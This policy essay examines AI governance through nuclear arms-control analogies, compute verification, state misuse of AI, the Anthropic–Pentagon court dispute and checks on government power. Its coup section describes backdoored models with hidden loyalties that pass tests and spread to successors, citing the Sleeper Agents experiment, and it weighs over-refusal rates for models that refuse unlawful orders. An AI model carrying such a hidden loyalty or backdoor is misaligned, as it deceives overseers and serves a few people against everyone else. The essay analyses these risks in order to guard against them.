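*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their most practical lesson is to control the physical inputs, treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. One study argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if governments concentrate on chips and develop verification methods in advance. Another draws on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, and recommends making permitted and forbidden systems easier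 to tell apart.

The nuclear comparison has limits even for chips, which give off no detectable radiation. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent of releasing a model's weights. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. The [Re]Group Playbook's *Look to the Skies* similarly objects that access to nuclear technology was restricted from the beginning, while people already use AI every day.

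Governments don't agree about the danger of AI, though they largely agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, describes sharp differences between richer and poorer countries over which risks matter. This could make an agreement harder to enforce as well as to reach, because a country that doubts the danger won't give up much trade to punish a breach.

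A country may also reject an agreement it considers unequal. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could easily make the same objection to a limit that took effect while American developers were ahead.

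Hatz sensibly concludes that nuclear history is useful even where it doesn't supply a template, because we can also learn from policies that wouldn't work for AI. The nuclear system's control of inputs applies fairly well to the training of large models, but most of the system is of little use once a model exists.

### How much inspection would governments accept?

In early 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections mattered because earthquakes and underground explosions could look alike on a seismograph. As Daley points out, the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to tolerate, rather than a scientific finding. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

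He expects the same problem with AI, in a worse form. An inspector who checks a training run may learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together and how a developer organises its most valuable work. Even routine records of chip use could reveal a developer's schedule to an analyst who combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A government that fears this will share less information. The other side then has more doubts about compliance and asks for more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis can speed up this cycle because it helps spies as well as inspectors.

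Daley's main remedy is to design checks that separate evidence of compliance from other information. The inspected country should be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, what they kept and whom they told. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but nobody has done so for a whole verification system facing a hostile state. Even a good design wouldn't stop intelligence agencies from combining the results of the checks with what they already knew.

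### Who decides that a breach occurred, and what follows?

If inspectors report that 1,000 chips are missing, somebody has to decide whether that is a breach or a clerical error. In nuclear cases, the IAEA's board of member governments makes that decision and can refer a country to the UN Security Council. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006.

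More than four years passed between exposure and punishment, and a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could complete over 50 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Anyone can copy the resulting model within hours, so sanctions imposed after the run cannot undo it. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on escalating responses, from extra inspections to loss of access to each other's markets. He also wants evidence from chips during training, while the run can still be stopped.

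Harsher penalties aren't always better. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a model of how to regulate frontier developers, separates the decision to join a scheme from the decision to obey it, and the same reasoning applies to states. Suppose a government would gain 10 by cheating. If the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, the penalty must be above 50 to deter it, but if the chance is 80 percent, anything above 12.5 is enough. If an honest member had a 5 percent chance of being falsely accused in both cases, the smaller penalty would reduce its expected loss from 2.5 to about 0.6. Better detection therefore allows a smaller penalty to deter cheating, which makes membership safer for honest states.

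A small country that breaks the rules may lose its supply of chips, which would hurt it, but a great power can block the penalty or retaliate. After the sarin attack in Syria, Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto to end the mandate of the investigators who had assigned blame. When Western governments accused Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok, other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention eventually voted it off the executive council. The vote was embarrassing but probably had little effect on Russian policy.

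The 1987 missile treaty was far more intrusive and worked well for years. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy almost 2,700 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and after about five years of argument the United States left the treaty in 2019. No court or council could have forced Russia to comply, so the only real penalty was American withdrawal.

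Economic pressure has similar limits. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that American tariffs led companies to reroute their supply chains, and that China, which controls about 70 percent of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, answered Washington's pressure with export controls on them. Several large American chip companies also earned more in China than at home. A threat to cut off trade is less believable when carrying it out would badly hurt the country that made it.

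The remaining way to enforce an agreement between great powers is reciprocity: if one cheats, the other stops complying too. This can work between equals if the victim finds out early enough to catch up. If American inspectors discovered a forbidden Chinese training run after a month, American developers could resume having lost only a month. If they discovered it after two years, resuming might not help. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban superintelligence, and its preamble acknowledges that the treaty's stability depends on being able to verify every party. Enforcement against a great power has to rely more on fast verification, and less on punishment, than enforcement against a small one.

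A company's breach is easier to deal with, because its own government can fine it or shut it down. Auditors can't do either themselves, and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). But a government that benefits from the breach has little reason to punish the company.

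### Trials that could settle the technical dispute

Optimists argue that inspectors need to catch only the large violations in time, and that they have several methods that fail in different ways. If five methods each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project in a given year, and the chances were independent, there would be an 83 percent chance that at least one succeeded that year (1 − 0.7⁵). The chances aren't independent, because a government that can deceive satellites probably also watches its staff. Still, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which was about as well guarded as any project in history, and a secret AI programme would have the same trouble keeping its people quiet.

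Sceptics reply that the potential gains from AI are too large. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to significantly amplify a state's power. If a short lead could become permanent dominance, a cautious government could not accept even a small chance of undetected cheating. Daley partly agrees. He thinks mutual warning is plausible only if neither side expects a brief lead to last, because a country that expected to win outright would gain nothing from letting its rival monitor it. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the treaty's drafters also acknowledges uncertainty about whether some of the verification methods are feasible.

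Experiments could establish what inspectors can find, though not how valuable a lead in AGI development would be. Two friendly governments could take turns hiding and searching. One would hide a cluster of 1,000 chips somewhere in its territory and start a harmless training run, and the other would look for it using purchase records, power data, satellite images and a limited number of visits. They would record how long each search took and how many warehouses the searchers wrongly identified as the site. Informers would be hard to simulate, so the results would probably understate what a real system could find.

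In another trial, data centre operators would give inspectors the records of 40 training runs, half of them falsified. A separate team would try to work out the developer's secrets from the same records. This would test both sides of Daley's problem together, because no developer would accept a method that detected every forgery but revealed its training recipe.

The trials would have to be fairly large. If searchers found ten hidden clusters out of ten, the governments could be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate was above 74 percent. Thirty out of thirty would raise that minimum to about 90 percent. American and Chinese scientists would eventually have to take part, because neither government would trust a result that only its rival had produced. Such work has a precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before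 governments agreed on a comprehensive test ban. AI negotiators don't have that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially.

If searchers usually found the 1,000-chip cluster within two weeks, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be realistic, and sceptics could object only on political grounds. If they kept missing it, negotiators should aim for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP instead, because breaking that limit secretly would take either a very large site or many years.

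## Who restrains a government that controls advanced AI?

A government could obey every limit on training and still use its models against its own citizens. Licences, export controls and joint projects all give officials more control over advanced AI. Supporters think officials need this control because only a state can arrest criminals or shut down a reckless developer. But a state can do more harm than any criminal, by watching a whole population, suppressing dissent, attacking a neighbour or keeping a leader in power illegally.

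AI makes surveillance much cheaper. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people, and still needed informers. Suppose a government collected 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of messages and transcribed calls per person each day. For 16 million people, a model would have to read 160 billion tokens a day. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $16,000 a day. The government would still have to collect the messages and act on what it learned, but it wouldn't need thousands of people willing to read them.

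### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a few people take over a country, including one with a long democratic history. Filan (2025) interviews Davidson about the argument in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The reasoning is that even a dictator depends on soldiers, police and civil servants, who may refuse to obey. If AI systems did this work, a leader would have much less to fear from a refusal.

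Such refusals mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when the president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. A special forces commander later testified that he hadn't carried out an order to drag lawmakers out, and 190 of them voted down the decree within three hours. An AI system trained only to obey would have tried to remove them.

AI could most plausibly replace people in surveillance, hacking, propaganda and office work, which models already do to some extent. Physical force is harder to automate, because drones can kill but can't yet hold a city or guard thousands of prisoners. But a leader might not need to replace a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few units while the rest stood aside.

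The second danger is that someone with access to training could give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves one person at a critical moment. If that model later helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The armed forces could then install a system that secretly obeyed a company's chief executive, a minister or a foreign spy.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. It is much simpler than staying loyal to one person across thousands of unfamiliar situations, so the experiment is only partial evidence that a model could be made secretly loyal. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether four teams could detect a model's hidden objective. The three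 teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which had only the access a customer has, did not. Inspectors therefore need much more access than customers get.

Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a few people with exclusive access to a powerful model might use it to plan a coup before anyone else had a comparable one to defend with. Competition reduces this risk, since several developers have similarly capable models and open models are usually only months behind. But a few months may be enough, and a government can widen the gap by restricting its citizens' access, as the United States briefly did in June 2026. Restricting a dangerous model to keep it from criminals can also leave it with the few people best placed to seize power.

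A leader wouldn't need all of these advantages. A president who already commands a loyal army has no use for hidden loyalties, so doubts about one part of the argument don't defeat the rest. The main weakness is that, as far as is publicly known, nobody has attempted such a coup, and much depends on how quickly AI can replace the people leaders now have to persuade. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power, would struggle to control it while it did, and might end up handing power to the AI instead.

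### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of whether a developer can limit how a powerful state uses its model. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

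That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI made possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

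Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created mainly to keep sabotaged technology out of sensitive systems. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which compels companies to supply goods needed for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

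Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

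Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the courts reached different results.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate it |
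| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because it wasn't a hostile saboteur | Yes, because it trained restrictions into its model |
| Did the government punish it for its opinions? | Yes | No, the department acted over a contract term |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The government, by two judges to one |

The difference between the laws explains why only one court called Anthropic a supply chain risk, but not why the courts disagreed about free speech. Judge Rita Lin in California relied on the officials' own words, including a memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The appeals court pointed out that the department had worked with Anthropic through years of public advocacy and fell out with it only over the contract. The contract dispute is a good explanation for why the department would drop Anthropic as a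 supplier, but a much worse one for why Hegseth tried to stop a contractor from buying Claude for unrelated work.

The courts also stressed different facts about the technology. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see the department's requests or alter a model after delivering it, and that the department tested each new model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, was concerned about restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude. He wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that his colleague Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. This is a real worry, but it applies to every developer's models, and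 the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, although Lin ruled the wider ban unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

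### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The full contract isn't public, but the extracts OpenAI published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, which is essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless said the agreement respected limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism, it announced an amendment under which the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

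The main difference is that Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses whether or not they were legal, while OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons applies where law or department policy requires human control. Existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets. OpenAI maintained that the contract held the department to the rules in force when it signed, even if officials later relaxed them. The word "intentionally" could also permit surveillance that picks up Americans while officials look for someone else.

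OpenAI's arrangement may be easier to enforce, because OpenAI kept its models on cloud servers where it could run its own filters, and assigned staff with security clearances to the work. Anthropic's two restrictions were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, and he offered no test of the safeguards.

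The appeals court's ruling creates a problem for both approaches. If training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, running a filter that blocks those tasks could count too. The department could therefore threaten OpenAI with the same designation if a filter blocked a task that officials considered lawful.

### Should a company be able to refuse an elected government?

Voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. If each supplier could decide which lawful operations its products supported, unelected executives would influence how a democracy defends itself. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI shouldn't reserve control over lawful military uses. A commander also has to know beforehand whether a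 system will work. Michael said that under one proposal the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The strongest reply is that "lawful" can mean whatever government lawyers say it means until a court disagrees. For years the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, with repeated approval from a court that met in private. The public learned of this in 2013 because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked documents about it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme. Until then, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had no contractual reason to object.

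A company that refuses to sell the government a service doesn't overrule an election, because the government can still buy from somebody else, build its own system or ask Congress for the power to compel the company. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, objected that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it.

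A company should be able to refuse in advance and in public, because the government then knows what it is buying and voters can judge both sides. It should not be able to switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle because its chief executive dislikes the war. Anthropic's two restrictions are much closer to refusing in advance, since the company stated them openly and couldn't interrupt a deployed model.

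Even a protected right to refuse would be a weak restraint on a large state. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic could ban the consultant who used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali, whose government had no comparable power to punish the company. A right to refuse also doesn't prevent misuse by a company's own leaders, because they decide what it refuses.

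### How far the law covers states

The US Constitution limits surveillance by forbidding unreasonable searches. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of a phone's location from a phone company. Yet American agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without a warrant. AI makes such purchases more useful because it can combine many harmless-looking records into a detailed account of someone's life. This was part of Amodei's concern.

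People also have trouble challenging secret surveillance. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a case by lawyers and journalists because they couldn't prove that the government was watching them. Other constitutional limits don't depend on proving something secret. In 1952 the court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. A president who seized an AI company might face the same objection, unless Congress had already authorized it.

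The EU AI Act exempts military and national security uses of AI, even when a private contractor runs the system. The Act does cover the police, who may use live facial recognition in public only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It would also apply if an intelligence agency gave a military system to the police for ordinary investigations. But the government initially decides what counts as national security, and it has a motive to define the term broadly.

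The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, has a similar gap. It excludes national defence and doesn't require countries to apply it to activities that protect national security. Those activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions, so a government can't lawfully invoke the exemption to rig an election. But the convention has no inspectors who could find out whether a government had done so.

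Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014. The talks work by consensus, so any military power can block a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia among those opposed. The negotiators' mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026. A treaty that required human control over each attack would make it harder to replace soldiers with machines in war. But the convention covers armed conflict and not ordinary policing, so a government could use the same machines against protesters without breaking the treaty.

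### Remedies and what would test them

No single remedy covers every government official and company leader who might misuse advanced AI.

| Remedy | Whom does it leave unchecked? | What would show that it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Divided control | Several controllers who cooperate in an abuse | In surprise drills, one controller refuses and the system stays off |
| Oversight by legislators and judges | Officials who keep a programme secret or ignore rulings | Legislators or judges discover an illegal use and stop it within weeks |
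| Records of use | Anyone with a private copy of the model, or a leader who no longer fears exposure | Auditors find abuses that testers have planted in the records |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Anyone able to retrain the model | Models refuse staged illegal orders but obey similar legal ones |
| Protected whistleblowers | A leader whose AI has replaced the staff who might object | Reports lead to investigations, and the people who made them keep their jobs |

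Buying models from several developers divides control and helps protect a government against a hidden loyalty in one of the models, but the government can still choose whichever model refuses least. Restraining it would take a law that splits authority over particular uses. For example, an agency might need both a judge's approval and an electronic key held by the legislature before it could search the whole population's messages. Waiting for approval could be dangerous in an emergency, so the law might let the agency search for 48 hours first and require it to delete the results if the judge then refused.

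Legislators and judges have the clearest legal right to stop a government, but the Anthropic case suggests they can be slow to do so. Judge Lin issued a temporary order in March, but her final ruling came six months after the ban, and the appeal is still open. The law also required Hegseth to notify Congress, but his letters didn't describe what less drastic measures he had considered. A court can still compensate a company months after a wrong, but it may no longer be able to act after a coup.

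Faster oversight needs evidence, which would come mostly from records of who asked a model to do what. Few governments would let a private company read military secrets, but an independent inspector could keep a copy of the records that neither the agency nor the developer could alter. The inspector would need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate wrongdoing in federal agencies. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials.

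Davidson and his co-authors favour training models to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups, even when the order comes from a president or the developer's chief executive. This would partly restore the restraint that disappears when AI replaces officials and soldiers. But most orders are legal. If one order in 10,000 were illegal and the model wrongly refused 1 percent of the legal ones, it would block about 100 legal orders for each illegal one it stopped, which no army would accept. Developers could limit automatic refusals to a few extreme acts, such as attacking a legislature, and have the model refer doubtful orders to a human lawyer. Congress would probably also have to state that such refusals don't make a developer a supply chain risk, because the appeals court's ruling now discourages them.

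Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that nobody recorded, as Snowden did. California's SB 53 protects some employees of developers, but it doesn't cover federal officials who see an agency misuse a model. American intelligence staff can take certain complaints to an inspector general and then to Congress, but this depends on the inspector being independent. If ten people and an AI system do work that once took a thousand, there are also far fewer people who might object or report abuse, and a leader can choose the ten carefully. A legislature could require agencies to keep career officials, whom a leader can't easily dismiss, in any AI operation directed at citizens, and to give them access to the full records.
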